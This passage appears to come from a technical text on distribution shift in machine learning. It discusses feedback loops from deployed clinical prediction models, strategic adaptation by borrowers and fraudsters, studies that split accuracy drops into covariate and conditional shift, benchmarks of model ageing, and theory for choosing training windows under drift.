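Suppose that out of every 100 intensive care patients with certain warning signs, 40 will die unless they get extra treatment, which would save half of them. A model learns the 40% risk and alerts doctors to anyone above 30%. The doctors treat these patients and only 20 die. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it learns that the warning signs mean a 20% risk and stops sending alerts for these patients. If doctors rely on the alerts, 40 patients die again, and the next retraining restarts the cycle, as in the bridge example. Real swings would be milder, because hospitals usually keep some older records and doctors don't depend on alerts alone.

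Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. After one retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged (Gotkine, 2023, *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*). The researchers kept the alert threshold at a level that caught 90% of deaths, so the retrained model would have sent many more false alarms to catch the same share.

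Using one model can also make another's data less reliable. I.M. Matters (2023), a medical news outlet, reports figures for two further scenarios. In one, the hospitals already used a model for acute kidney injury, and a newly trained mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the other, they introduced both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

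A helpful model can appear to perform badly even if it is never retrained. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose real ability to predict never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%. The measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%, because successful treatment made correct alerts look like false alarms. Records of patients without an alert were still reliable, since the model had not influenced their care. Ansari and colleagues can correct the other figures, but only with a good estimate of how much the treatment helps.

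Using a model can also make its predictions come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital uses its blood-oxygenating machine only for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model gives such patients a zero chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that harm patients in this way but stay as accurate as before, and finds that a loss of accuracy may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that judges models only by accuracy might therefore withdraw a helpful model and keep a harmful one.

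These results come from simulations and thought experiments, and it is hard to tell how large such effects are in working hospitals. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for nearly every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a new model on records up to May 2014 and found no significant decline in its performance through 2017. This is reassuring about drift in general, but not about drift caused by using the score, because an older version was in use throughout. Any influence that version had would be in both the training and the test data, and would only show up once the health service replaced it.

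A decline in performance after a model goes into use does not show that the model caused it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation, and the calibration of all four worsened. The decline was more closely associated with missing and delayed input data than with changes in the patients. Changes in how staff work and record data might explain this without any feedback from the predictions.

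### People who adapt on purpose

Patients don't try to mislead a model, but loan applicants and fraudsters may. Perdomo and colleagues simulated such applicants using a public credit dataset and a logistic regression that predicts default. In the simulation, applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Changing a feature from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)²/(2ε), and an applicant gains as much as the risk score falls. If the model gives the feature a weight of θ, the best choice is

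x′ = x − εθ.

Suppose each open credit line adds 0.5 to the score and ε is 2, so every applicant closes one line. In the simulation, closing a line doesn't affect whether they repay, so an applicant with three lines now has the default risk that an applicant with four used to have. P(Y|X) has changed even though no applicant has become more or less likely to default.

In this simple case, retraining once solves the problem. If the logistic model was correct at the start, retraining only has to add 0.5 to everyone's score. The weight on credit lines stays at 0.5, so applicants have no reason to change anything else. More generally, a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that repeated retraining converges if features are hard enough to change. The simulated applicants follow a formula, so the simulation tests the theory but doesn't show how much real borrowers manipulate their records.

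Fraudsters are less likely to change their behavior in the same way as everyone else. For example, a bank might process 9,000 honest transfers below $1,000 and 1,000 honest transfers above it, along with 45 small frauds and 100 large ones. The fraud rate is 0.5% for small transfers and 9.1% for large ones, so the bank checks the large ones. Ninety of the fraudsters making large transfers then switch to small ones, while honest customers don't change their behavior. The fraud rate becomes 1.5% for small transfers and 1.0% for large ones. After retraining its model on these records, the bank checks small transfers instead, and the fraudsters go back to large ones.

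A small change in the model, from ranking large transfers slightly higher to ranking small ones slightly higher, makes most of the fraud switch from one size of transfer to the other. The sensitivity ε is therefore very large, and the condition for retraining to settle fails. The bank could reduce the incentive to switch by checking a random share of both large and small transfers, but it would then miss some frauds that its latest model would have caught.

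## What studies of real data show about which change does the damage

The examples so far used made-up numbers, so the cause of each failure was known. When a real model does worse in another town or a later year, the mix of objects and the dependence have usually both changed. The model's owner needs to know how much of the damage each change caused, because reweighting old records can help with a new mix of objects but not with a new dependence.

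### Dividing a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to divide the damage. One can compare the old and new dependence only on objects that occur in both source and target. They therefore define an artificial mix of objects, the shared distribution, which gives most weight to objects that are common in both:

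p_C(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + p_T(x)].

Write L_S(x) for the model's average loss on objects with features x under the source dependence, and L_T(x) for its loss under the target dependence. E_S, E_C and E_T are averages over the source, shared and target mixes. Then

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = (E_C[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + E_C[L_T − L_S] + (E_T[L_T] − E_C[L_T]).

In the middle term, the dependence changes while the mix of objects stays the same, so this term measures the damage from conditional shift. In the other two terms, only the mix changes.

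Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, and old patients are harder to predict than young ones.

| Model's error rate | Young | Old | Source mix (80% young) | Shared mix (50% young) | Target mix (20% young) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dependence | 10% | 20% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Target dependence | 15% | 30% | 18% | 22.5% | 27% |

The error rate rises from 12% at the old hospital to 27% at the new one. The method splits this rise into three steps, from 12% to 15%, then to 22.5%, then to 27%. It attributes 7.5 percentage points each to conditional shift and covariate shift.

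This split depends on where one compares the two dependences. They differ by 6 points on the source mix and 9 points on the target mix, so conditional shift could account for 40% of the drop when compared on the source mix, 50% on the shared distribution, or 60% on the target mix. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution made little difference to their conclusions, but a share close to one half still doesn't show clearly which change did more damage.

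All of the model's errors on objects that appear only in the target data count as covariate shift, because those objects have no weight in the shared mix. This would apply to children if only the new hospital treated them.

To estimate the averages over the shared mix, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish source records from target records, as in importance weighting. With equal numbers of each, a source record's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the target, and a target record's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the source. This avoids the very large weights that ordinary importance weighting can produce, but if the two groups hardly overlap, there is little to compare. The method needs some recorded outcomes from the target, but fewer than it would take to train a new model.

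### Tests with a known cause

To check the method, Cai and colleagues used people's census answers to predict whether they had a job. They trained a model on data from West Virginia, applied it to data from Maryland, and deliberately left education out of the features. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated, so leaving it out created a hidden variable whose distribution differed between the states, which should produce conditional shift.

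Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.29 points of the drop, or about three-quarters, to conditional shift, with a standard error of about 1 point. It attributed 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two changes in the mix of people. When the researchers added education to the features and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

They also constructed the opposite case by training on people aged 25 or younger and testing on the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points to the change in the mix of people and almost nothing to conditional shift. In a milder version, the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones. The change in the mix of people again caused nearly all the damage, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

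### Moving a model to another place

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to five datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Three come from a US census survey, and the other two record taxi rides and traffic accidents. Liu and colleagues call their collection of comparisons WhyShift.

They began with relative regret, which compares a model trained on the source, f_S, with the best model of the same type for the target:

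relative regret = R_T(f_S) / min R_T(f) − 1.

If the old model is wrong about 27% of target patients and the best model for them is wrong about 18%, the relative regret is 50%. Relative regret includes only the error that a better rule could remove. The conditional term in the decomposition also includes error from outcomes becoming harder to predict, which made up more than half of the lender's extra error in the recession.

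Relative regret was small in five comparisons that researchers often use to test models across demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. A model trained on one group was close to the best available for the other. Researchers can therefore learn little about conditional shift from these tests, so Liu and colleagues chose other comparisons to cover a wider range. The drops below are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

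| Outcome | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
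| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York state, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 points | 0% |

Beyond these examples, Liu and colleagues report 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. Conditional shift caused over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which conditional shift was the primary cause, without explaining why this is lower than 87.2%.

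The number 169 is doubtful too, because it is the total number of pairs in all six natural settings, including the one from 2010 to 2017, which lost only 6.4 points and so missed the 8-point threshold. Also, 87.2% can't be a share of 169 pairs, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. Both 87.2% and 70.2% would fit 47 pairs. The percentages probably describe a smaller group that passed the threshold.

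Whatever the exact number, the pairs are not independent evidence. By the paper's counts, 150 of the 169 pairs come from three census tasks, each with one source state. If California is unusual in a way that matters for income, that affects all 50 comparisons that start there. The result is good evidence that conditional shift often causes most of the performance drop when someone applies a census model to another state, but weaker evidence about tabular data in general.

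An August 2025 revision of the study covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Liu and colleagues again found that conditional shift was the most common kind, and that methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

### English in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the conditional shift in their tables. They tested this for the move from California to Puerto Rico by looking for people with the same features whose outcomes differed most between the two places. Using one model, they identified college-educated people working roughly full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs require a lot of communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a feature from the census survey for how well each person speaks English.

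| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% |

The new feature removed most of the drop without any training data from Puerto Rico. But it raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so someone who chose features by how much they improved accuracy on source data would probably have left it out. It also did not noticeably help a model moved from California to South Dakota.

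This fits the earlier account of hidden variables. Once English proficiency is a feature, a difference in how many people speak English well is covariate shift, which the model can handle if California has enough people who do and enough who don't. Photos and text usually contain most of what is needed to determine the label, and Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift to be rarer there unless the labels are very noisy.

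### Do results about places apply to time?

WhyShift's one featured comparison over time gave the opposite result. Conditional shift accounted for only 13%, or about 0.8 points, of the 6.4-point drop from 2010 to 2017. Liu and colleagues write that among the natural shifts they studied, covariate shift is "only prominent in temporal shifts".

Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in satellite images. They took an ordinary network trained to recognise land use in images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It lost 7.4 points, almost none of them because of conditional shift. However, the proportions of images from different world regions also changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

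A plausible reason for the difference between places and times is that more hidden variables differ between two distant places than between two nearby years in the same place. California and Puerto Rico differ in language, wages and industry, while New York in 2017 still had much in common with New York in 2010.

But a recession or a new tax can also change a dependence quickly. A comparison of two years will miss a recession that starts and ends between them, and a comparison that includes one may overstate how common conditional shift usually is. One state and one outcome are far too little evidence to settle the question, but they do show that the 87.2% figure for places should not be applied to models that simply get older.

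In the satellite study, how much of the loss comes from each kind of shift also depends on how the model represents its input. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to the features the network had learned, not to the raw images. A second network, trained to produce similar features for source and target images, lost only 1.7 points to covariate shift, but its loss from conditional shift rose to 5.3 points and it did no better on the later images. A network that has learned to ignore the differences between old and new images may produce similar features for two images with different land uses.

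### A benchmark that points to the outcome rate

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Their benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, medicine and public policy. They tested 19 methods on source and target groups separated by attributes such as school, insurance type, race or region. None of the tasks separates the groups by time.

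The drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the difference in the outcome rate, P(Y), between source and target. Measures of conditional shift showed no clear relationship with the drop. Source accuracy and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may cause most of what remains, but they call this finding exploratory.

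Conditional shift can change P(Y), so the two aren't competing explanations. In the lender's example, the overall default rate nearly doubled when recessions became more common, because the default rates for given features changed. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), though they acknowledge that the term normally has a narrower meaning. Their correlation therefore doesn't show that P(X|Y) stayed the same, and the odds correction for label shift only works if it did.

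Part of the correlation may also come from how accuracy is calculated. A model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate when 10% of outcomes are "yes" and 70% accurate when 30% are, even though it has learned nothing about the features. Real models do learn from the features, but their accuracy often depends on the outcome rate too.

The drops varied widely. Ordinary tree models lost 34 points when predicting students' answers at new schools and 23 points on home equity loans, but under 7 points on 11 of the 15 tasks. The four tasks with the largest drops also had the largest changes in P(Y), so they contribute heavily to the correlation.

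Moving between regions did surprisingly little damage in TableShift. Models predicting income lost only 1.3 points, while a similar model in WhyShift lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico. One likely reason is that TableShift's models trained on several regions before being tested on another, while WhyShift's trained on one state. Liu and colleagues also chose their featured targets partly to illustrate strong conditional shift, so their examples don't show how large the loss usually is.

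### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

The two benchmarks also give different results on whether the best model on the source is the best on the target. In image classification and question answering, earlier researchers found that a model's accuracy on new data rises with its accuracy on the source, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". If it holds, a developer can choose a model by its source accuracy even when the target is unknown.

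Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across all of TableShift's models and tasks. But this correlation can be high even if the two accuracies are negatively correlated within each task. Suppose two models score 90% and 88% on the source of an easy task, and 85% and 87% on its target. On a hard task they score 70% and 68% on the source, and 62% and 64% on the target. The correlation across these four results is 0.98, even though the model that does better on the source does worse on the target on both tasks.

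Liu and colleagues instead compared thousands of versions of 22 algorithms on each source-target pair separately. They used R² to measure how well a straight line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 when source accuracy does not help predict target accuracy. It was 0.84 for the constructed age shift and 0.75 for the shift from 2010 to 2017, the two cases in which covariate shift dominated. R² was at most 0.51 in the comparisons between places, and 0.04 for accidents in California and Oregon.

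Among those places, a larger share of conditional shift did not always mean a worse fit. The taxi comparison, at 100% conditional shift, had a better fit than the accident comparison, at 60%. How the dependence changes probably also matters. If every default rate doubles, the model that ranked applicants most accurately before the change still does, but if risky and safe applicants swap places, a model that was more accurate before will make more mistakes.

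### How much models lose with age

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measures how well models trained on past data perform on later data. It uses five datasets: satellite images, school portraits, news headlines, titles of research papers and hospital records. On average, performance was 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training years. None of the 13 training methods tested closed the gap.

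Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop in performance, so the figure doesn't estimate how much a typical model loses. They also looked for gradual declines and left out sudden ones. The benchmark is useful for testing remedies, but not for estimating how often they are needed.

One of their background examples is a model in real use that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it predicted twice as many cases as there were. Different people may have been searching, or people with the same symptoms may have begun to search differently, and the size of the error alone doesn't show which.

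Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments on 32 datasets: fifteen on flight delays, eleven on share prices, four on waiting times at hospital outpatient facilities, and two on the weather in Basel. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of dataset and model type, using four types of model. In each trial, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it at a randomly chosen later time, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training.

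Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. For others, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became much more variable, which a hospital that monitors only the average would miss. The models had started out well, and the data had no abrupt changes in the outcome, so the decline is not simply due to bad models or obvious breaks in the records.

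Vela and colleagues found that, on one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then became very inaccurate, while a linear model stayed accurate. The expected error of a fixed rule cannot change unless the joint distribution P(X,Y) does, so they go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data cannot fully explain. Their results do show that a change too subtle to notice on a chart can make one model much less accurate while barely affecting another.

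For example, a random forest trained on a year of share prices predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't forecast a price above the highest one in that year. If the price rises steadily, covariate shift will eventually make the forest fail, even if tomorrow's price still depends on today's in the same way. A linear model may continue the trend without difficulty.

The hospital waiting times may also involve a dependence that changes over time. When Vela and colleagues refitted a linear model on successive three-month periods, the influence of the waiting patients' average age was sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes absent. However, such estimates can also fluctuate when features are correlated and each period has limited data, even if the relationship stays the same.

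Other clinical results are also mixed. The sepsis models discussed earlier got much worse, and a change in diagnosis codes was a major cause. Scotland's emergency admission model showed no significant decline. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to how well it still performs unless we also know what has changed since it was trained.

### Why accurate models often lose more

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared many types of neural network on data covering longer periods. They summarised each type's results in a temporal drift matrix, where the entry M_ij is the performance on period j of a model whose training data end with period i. The diagonal entries show performance on the period in which training ended, and the entries with j later than i show performance on future periods. The decay is the difference between the average of the diagonal entries and the average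 of the future entries.

The first dataset contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell male from female students. A small network that treats the photo as a plain list of pixels was 69.3% accurate on the diagonal and lost 7.1 points on future years. A medium-sized convolutional network, which detects local patterns anywhere in the photo, started at 92.8% but lost 13.9 points. Networks trained beforehand on other images, with only a final layer fitted to the portraits, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

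Holzinger and Colletti explain this by the details each network uses. A convolutional network can find the small features that best separate the sexes in a particular period, but these may change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions partly support this explanation. With training data up to 1970, the pixels that influenced a large convolutional network were mostly around the eyes, while those that influenced the pixel-list network were spread over the whole photo, including the background.

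The sex of the student in a given photo does not change, so for the full image this is mostly covariate shift. But a network that relies on hair length may be affected by conditional shift in that feature, because long hair was stronger evidence of a female student in some decades than in others.

The same trade-off appeared when models predicted star ratings from the text of 300,000 product reviews from 2014 to 2023. Recurrent networks, which read words in order, had the lowest error at first, as low as 0.68 on a squared-error measure that weights each rating equally, but their error rose by up to 0.13 on later reviews. A simpler network that averages the words and ignores their order started with an error of about 0.76, which rose by less than 0.09.

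The more accurate models lost more over time but still performed better on future data. On future portraits, the convolutional network was about 79% accurate, against 62% for the pixel-list network. On future reviews, the recurrent networks had a slightly lower average error than the simpler one. Holzinger and Colletti found that the order reverses if the gap in time is long enough, so the better choice depends on how soon someone will retrain the model.

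The portrait result also looks different when measured against the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The convolutional network started 42.8 points above chance and lost about a third of that advantage. The pixel-list network had less to lose, since it started only 19.3 points above chance, but it lost slightly more than a third of its advantage. By this measure, its accuracy declined at least as fast as the convolutional network's.

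Data on students' answers give stronger support for the claim that complex models age faster. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* tested models over five school years starting in 2019. After four years, the simplest model had lost about 0.03 of AUC, and the largest, with over 12 million parameters, had lost about 0.17. The largest model also took individual exercises as input, while simpler ones grouped them by skill, so a change in the exercises could hurt it more. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since a recurrent network with 734,000 parameters declined less than an attention-based one with 263,000.

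In both Hand's bank loans and the tables that Rubachev and colleagues studied, fine detail helped on the source but helped much less after a shift. Holzinger and Colletti found an exception on abstracts of research papers, where their main types of network were within a point of one another before the shift and all lost a similar 2.7 to 3.4 points after it. This exception fits the explanation, because a model that gains no advantage from extra detail on the source has none to lose after a shift.

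The evidence is incomplete because the networks differed in size as well as design, and the smallest versions of several types lost less accuracy on the portraits than the larger ones. Holzinger and Colletti also did not isolate the details that changed, so their explanation of why accurate models lose more is plausible but untested.

### Harder cases or an outdated model

A fall in accuracy over time doesn't prove that a model is out of date, because the new cases may be harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, found signs of this in the school portraits. In images from 1955 to 1964, the two sexes form fairly distinct groups in the features a network extracts, but the groups increasingly overlap over the following decades.

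Their remedy is to divide an old model's accuracy by the accuracy of one trained on the later period itself:

transfer ratio = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Suppose a model from 1960 is 70% accurate on portraits from 1980. If a model trained in 1980 would reach 95%, the ratio is 0.74 and the old model is badly out of date. If the new one would reach only 75%, the ratio is 0.93, and retraining would gain little. Anyone with a drift matrix can calculate this by dividing each entry by the diagonal entry for the same test period.

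Iovine and colleagues found that a network for satellite images kept at least 60% of a newer model's accuracy for about five years on average. The 60% threshold is very lenient, and they could test only about six years ahead.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and overlook a harmful shift because the model's error is falling. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of tables from industry, includes a loan default dataset in which a model's error seems to fall over time. *TabReD* points out that the shift may still be harming the model's predictions, since a model trained on the later data would have done even better. In other datasets from the collection, the error rose steadily or followed the seasons. A transfer ratio would reveal an outdated model in all of these cases, but it requires enough recent outcomes to train a new model.

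### Language models and the date of a text

Lazaridou and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that language models are worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that their predictions get worse the later the text was written.

The two kinds of shift are easy to confuse in next-word prediction, where X is the preceding text and Y is the next word. An article about a new disease is covariate shift if its sentences are unfamiliar but follow the same rules of language. After an election, "the prime minister is" may be followed by a different name. This is conditional shift, because the same X now has a different Y. Stating the date in the text makes it part of X, but the model still has no examples from dates after its training ended.

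The correct category for a text can also change over time. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" used to be a phrase mainly from computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. A model that sees only a paper's title should then change its prediction for the same words. If there are simply more papers on an established topic, the mix of titles changes, but the correct category for each title may stay the same.

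The losses of about 3 points on research abstracts don't separate these effects, and they may understate how much a language model's performance declines over time. Holzinger and Colletti divided papers from 2000 to 2025 into periods, but all of their main networks used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019. A network trained on papers up to 2005 therefore used representations learned from much later text. The researchers suggest that this prior exposure to the vocabulary kept the losses small. DeBERTa-v3, another pretrained language model, lost 6.5 points on the abstracts even though it was the steadiest model on product reviews, so a model that is stable on one kind of text may not be stable on another.

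## How fast a changing dependence can be followed

Refitting a model to recent cases can't always keep up with a changing dependence. Suppose that before each new object, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the correct answer is "yes" for every object or "no" for every object. Both rules are simple, and the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. It will still be wrong half the time, however many examples it has seen, because past tosses carry no information about the next one.

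Widmer and Kubat give this as an extreme example of why any guarantee has to assume limits on the change. Theorists have limited either how much the rule may change from one example to the next or how often it may change.

### How much recent data to use

Most of the theory limits the drift rate, D, defined here as the most that the probability of any event can change from one example to the next. Suppose each object has exactly one correct answer at any given step, and the mix of objects stays the same. If D = 0.0001, the correct answer changes for at most one object in 10,000 at each step, but after 1,000 steps it may have changed for up to a tenth of all objects.

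Suppose a learner fits its rule to a window of the latest r examples. If nothing changed, the rule's error would exceed that of the best rule in the family by an amount of order √(d/r). Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of objects that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules with nine features and an intercept, d is 10. Drift adds to this error, because the oldest examples in the window come from a distribution that may differ from the present one by about rD. Leaving out constant factors, we get

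excess error ≈ √(d/r) + rD.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−½√d × r^(−3/2) + D = 0, so r = (d/(4D²))^(1/3).

With this window, the error bound is about 1.89 × (dD)^(1/3). For d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 examples and the bound is about 0.19.

| Window | Statistical error, √(d/r) | Drift error, rD | Sum |
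|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 2,500 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.03 |

With a window of 630 examples, adding one older example lowers the statistical error by 0.0001 and raises the drift error by the same amount. With 2,500, it lowers the statistical error by only 0.000013 but still raises the drift error by 0.0001. Data from before the best window therefore add more error than they remove, even though every record is accurate.

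These numbers are only a guide, because the formula treats every example in the window as if it were as outdated as the oldest one. If the drift is steady, the average example is half as outdated, so the drift error is rD/2, the best window is 1,000 and the bound is 0.15.

Because of the cube root, the drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error. A family with eight times the VC dimension needs a window twice as long and has twice the excess error. This may be partly why the more complex rule in Hand's bank loan example lost its lead, since fine detail takes more data to learn, and some of those data are out of date by the time there are enough.

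Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit Long with proving in 1998 that a learner can achieve an excess error of order (dD)^(1/3). The result holds even when outcomes are noisy and no rule in the family is correct. Barve and Long showed that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. These results assume that the examples are independent and the learner knows a limit on D.

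### When some rule is always right

A learner can follow faster change if some rule in the family is always exactly right. A rule that is wrong about 5% of objects then has only a 0.6% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples, so the learner can quickly rule it out. When outcomes are noisy, even the best rule makes mistakes, and the learner needs many more examples to tell it from a worse one.

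Without noise, the statistical error is of order d/r instead of √(d/r), up to a logarithmic factor. Minimising d/r + rD gives a window of √(d/D) and an error of 2√(dD). In the example, the window is 316 and the error is about 0.06, compared with 630 and 0.19 with noise. To halve the error, the drift now only has to be four times slower.

Helmbold and Long began this line of work in the early 1990s. They assume that a rule in the family determines every outcome and that successive rules disagree on at most a share D of objects. Their method keeps the error below ε if D is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also prove that for linear rules with n features, no method can keep the error below ε if D is greater than another constant times ε²/n. Long later removed the factor ln(1/ε) from the first bound.

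*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) keeps the assumption that some rule is always right and adds that the mix of objects is fixed. But it lets the drift rate vary, and the learner doesn't need to know the rate. Because there is no noise, only drift can make old outcomes conflict with the current rule. In a window of 316 examples with D = 0.0001, the current rule contradicts at most about five outcomes on average. The method finds the longest recent window in which some rule makes at most about d mistakes, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and uses that rule. When the drift rate is constant, its error is of order √(dD log(1/D)).

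Most real datasets contain some noise. For example, two of the lender's applicants can have the same features and different outcomes. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the square-root rate can still hold with some noise. They assume that one rule in the family always gives the more likely outcome, and that the other outcome never has a probability above η, which is less than one half. The best achievable excess error is then of order √(dD/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithms. With η at 20%, this is only about 29% larger than without noise.

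However, the method that achieves this has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes in each window, which can take impractically long to compute. Ma and colleagues also give a fast method for linear rules, provided that no object lies too close to the boundary. Its error exceeds η by an amount that depends on the cube root of D, which is 0.046 for D = 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the square root.

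Fast methods probably can't do much better. Ma and colleagues construct a problem in which the correct answer is "yes" for every object until near the end, when it becomes "no" for a slowly growing group. Random label flips hide the change. They prove that a broad class of fast methods, which compute low-degree polynomials of the data, cannot reliably detect the change. This is strong evidence, but the proof doesn't cover every fast method.

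### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

In practice, nobody tells the learner the drift rate, and it is often impossible to estimate because each moment supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal solve this problem by testing whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. For every rule in the family, compare its error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. Take the largest difference.
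3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), double the window and return to step 2. S(r) is a limit on the statistical error with r examples.
4. If the difference is larger, or too few examples remain to double the window, stop and fit the rule to the latest r examples.

If the difference is small, doubling the window adds little drift error and is worth doing because it lowers the statistical error. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the distribution must have changed during the latest 2r examples, so any longer window may contain harmful old data.

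The learner doesn't have to check the rules one at a time. It can flip the outcomes of the newer half of the 2r examples and train a rule on all of them. A rule that fits these altered data well is right about the older half and wrong about the newer half. If the lowest possible error rate on the altered data is e, the largest difference in step 2 is ½ − e. (This shortcut requires that for every rule, the family also contains the opposite rule.)

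Here is what the algorithm would do with d = 10 and a steady drift of D = 0.0001 in one direction, if we use √(d/r) for S(r) and ignore chance:

| Window r | Largest difference, rD/2 | Limit, 4√(d/r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Double |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.28 | Double |
| 4,096 | 0.205 | 0.198 | Stop |

The best window for steady drift was 1,000, with a bound of 0.15, but the algorithm chooses 4,096, which has a bound of 0.25. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the bound for the chosen window is within a constant factor of the best one, apart from a very small logarithmic term, but the constants in the proof are large.

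The algorithm loses little accuracy when there is no drift. With a million examples from one distribution, it would normally reach a window of 524,288, where √(d/r) is 0.004. For a learner that kept to 630 examples because D might be 0.0001, √(d/r) would stay at 0.13. Testing many windows does make it more likely that some test gives a misleading result by chance, so part of the error bound changes from √(log(1/δ)/T) to √(log(log(T+1)/δ)/T), where T is the number of examples and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For a million examples and a δ of 5%, this part grows by about 37%.

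An adaptive window can also be much better than one based on the drift rate. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case in which the correct answers for two small groups of objects keep switching. The distribution changes by D at almost every step, but no past distribution differs from the current one by more than D. A learner that relies only on the drift rate would discard most of its data, while the adaptive algorithm can use nearly all of it.

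S(r) also has to be known in advance, and it is a worst-case value. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the example of an online retailer that wants to know how its sales are divided among products. The earlier algorithm needs a fixed list of products, but retailers add and remove them. If the retailer has 10,000 products and 100 of them make up almost all sales, the worst-case formula overstates the statistical error about tenfold, so the algorithm keeps old sales data for too long. The new algorithm estimates the statistical error from the data and doesn't require the number of products.

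Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate the latest value of a series without choosing a window. They use wavelets to split the series into changes on different time scales, remove the changes small enough to be noise, and compute the estimate from the rest. For classification, their method trains one rule instead of one for each doubling of the window length, but its error bound is larger by a factor of order log n for n examples.

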